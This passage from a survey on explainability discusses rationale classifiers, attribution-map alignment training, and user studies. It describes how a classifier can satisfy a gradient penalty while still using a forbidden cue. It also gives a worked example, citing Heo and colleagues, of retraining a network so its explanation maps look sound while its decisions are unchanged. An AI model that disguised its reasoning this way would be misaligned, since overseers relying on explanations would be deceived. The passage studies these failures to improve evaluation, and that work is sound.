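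Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the selections could carry such a signal. They trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words. For film reviews with two possible labels, this classifier predicted the answers of three such systems with 52% to 63% accuracy, where chance was 50%. For news articles with four possible topics, its accuracy was 35% to 42%, where chance was 25%. The positions contained some information about the answers. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors used that information, but nothing in the design prevented them from using it.

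They also give an invented example of how training a system to match people's rationales could make the problem worse. A reviewer of a film about the history of Iran is disappointed only that it is so short. The classifier labels the review negative because it associates the word "Iran" with negative reviews. Its selector was trained on human rationales, in which people avoid giving such a reason, so it picks "disappointed" instead. That word matches the human rationale perfectly, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the classifier's answer.

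### Training for a high score

Developers can add importance alignment to a model's training objective. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) introduced an influential version in *Right for the Right Reasons*. A person marks the input parts that should not matter, and training penalises the network for having large gradients there:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda_1 \sum_i \Bigl(M_i\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \sum_k \log p_k\Bigr)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

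Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels, $M_i$ is 1 if the person ruled out part $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_k$ is the network's probability for label $k$. The last term keeps the weights $\theta_j$ small.

A network can satisfy the penalty while still relying on the forbidden part. Suppose a classifier scores "locomotive" as $3\min(b, 1)$, where $b$ is how strongly the rails appear, and $b$ is 2 in every training photograph. Changing the rails slightly doesn't affect the score, so the gradient and the penalty are both 0. But removing the rails would lower the score from 3 to 0. If a developer used gradients to measure alignment, the classifier would appear to ignore the rails.

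In their chest X-ray experiment, Baniecki and colleagues trained the attribution maps directly. They rescaled each map to values between 0 and 1 and added its squared distance from the radiologists' outline to the usual training objective. In a second version, they used an inverted outline to push the maps outside the original one. The effect was even larger for an enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central part of the chest, than for atelectasis. The original network had a hit rate of 0.36 and an AUC of 0.83. Training with the radiologists' outline raised the hit rate to 0.93, and training with the inverted outline lowered it to 0.00. Both versions had an AUC of 0.87.

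The two versions weren't always equally accurate, and a large difference between their maps didn't always come with a large difference in performance. Baniecki and colleagues repeated the procedure with three network designs and four attribution methods. For one image transformer with SmoothGrad maps, the AUC was 0.724 after training towards the outlines and 0.723 after training away from them, although the share of importance inside the outlines differed by about 0.17. For a convolutional network with integrated gradients, the AUC was 0.76 in one direction and 0.61 in the other, although the maps hardly differed.

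Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) had already shown in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* that further training can alter a network's maps with little loss of accuracy. A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a classifier uses only the rails, so its score is $S = b$. Two neighbouring pixels on the engine, $a$ and $c$, have the same brightness in every photograph. Someone who wants the classifier to look sound changes the score to

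$$S' = b + 10\,(a - c)$$

Since $a$ and $c$ are equal in every photograph, $S'$ equals $S$ on all of them. But the gradient is now 10 for $a$, −10 for $c$ and only 1 for the rails, so the map peaks on the engine. Hiding the whole engine shows that the map is misleading, because it sets both pixels to the same value and leaves the score unchanged. Hiding only pixel $a$ would not show this, because the two pixels would then differ.

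An alignment score that was part of the training objective can't show by itself that training changed what the model does, so it needs support from a test that wasn't part of the objective. The easiest option is to measure alignment with a different attribution method. Most of the gains from Admoni and colleagues' training for self-consistency disappeared under this test. Swapping or hiding whole regions is more direct, as is testing accuracy on data without the cue. In a test of this more direct kind, the neural harmonizer made a network's decisions about partly hidden pictures more human-like without training on that task, which suggests that training for alignment can change what a model does.

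### Does a good match reward persuasion?

Jacovi and Goldberg object to pursuing plausibility at all. They argue that people explain things for different purposes, such as teaching, finding errors, assigning blame and persuading others. Someone who asks why a model made a decision wants to understand it, not to hear a convincing defence. A system that learns to produce plausible explanations learns to persuade, even when its answer is wrong. They therefore regard the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue and liken the result to a lie rather than an innocent mistake.

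In *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue that people use explanations to judge whether to believe a speaker, because a sensible explanation usually goes with a correct decision and a strange one with an error. If developers optimise a model's explanations to look sensible whether or not its decisions are right, users lose this clue. A doctor who sees a neat outline around a tumour in every scan, including the scans that the model misread, cannot tell from the outlines which results to doubt.

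The objection is convincing when the score is used as a target for the explanation, but weaker when it is used to measure the model. Wang and Wang hold that a mismatch between a map and prior knowledge comes from a fault in the model, and that the purpose of explanations is to find such mismatches. Jacovi and Goldberg's own account leaves room for this view, because they say that users who understand the steps a model took can judge whether those steps were sensible. An alignment score automates that judgement over thousands of inputs.

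This use is fair only if the developer chose the attribution method for its faithfulness, before seeing how well its maps matched the human record. Otherwise the developer may pick the method that makes the model look best. Faithfulness is also not quite enough, because readers have to interpret the map correctly. In the suppressor example, the map is faithful, but someone who reads importance as evidence for the label will misunderstand it. Readers may also misunderstand the selected words in the two-component classifiers, because they assume that the words' meaning led to the answer.

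### Do the scores predict how well people work with a model?

If a better match helps users, they should make better decisions with high-scoring maps. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this with 320 laypeople and 11 experts in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*. Participants saw a picture with an image classifier's label and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw an attribution map, while others saw similar pictures from the training data.

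Attribution maps helped people no more than similar pictures did. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people who saw maps did worse than the classifier alone. Automatic scores for the maps, including the pointing game, correlated poorly with how well people and the classifier performed together.

This is evidence against using alignment scores to choose an attribution method that will help users. It is weaker evidence about how to choose a model, because Nguyen and colleagues compared ways of explaining a classifier's answers rather than classifiers that relied on different parts of the picture. A model that relies on the engine might still be easier to work with than one that relies on the rails, even if attribution maps don't help anyone see the difference.

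Other studies give little reason to expect maps to help. Haufe and colleagues cite several in which explanations did not improve how well people and AI systems performed together, and one in which people accepted recommendations whether or not they were correct. If people behave that way, a map that matches their expectations could do harm by making a wrong answer more convincing.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that people may misunderstand the maps. In their sentiment classifier, the word "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48 in one review. A user might infer that words with a more positive meaning would score at least as high, but only 3.1% of them did.
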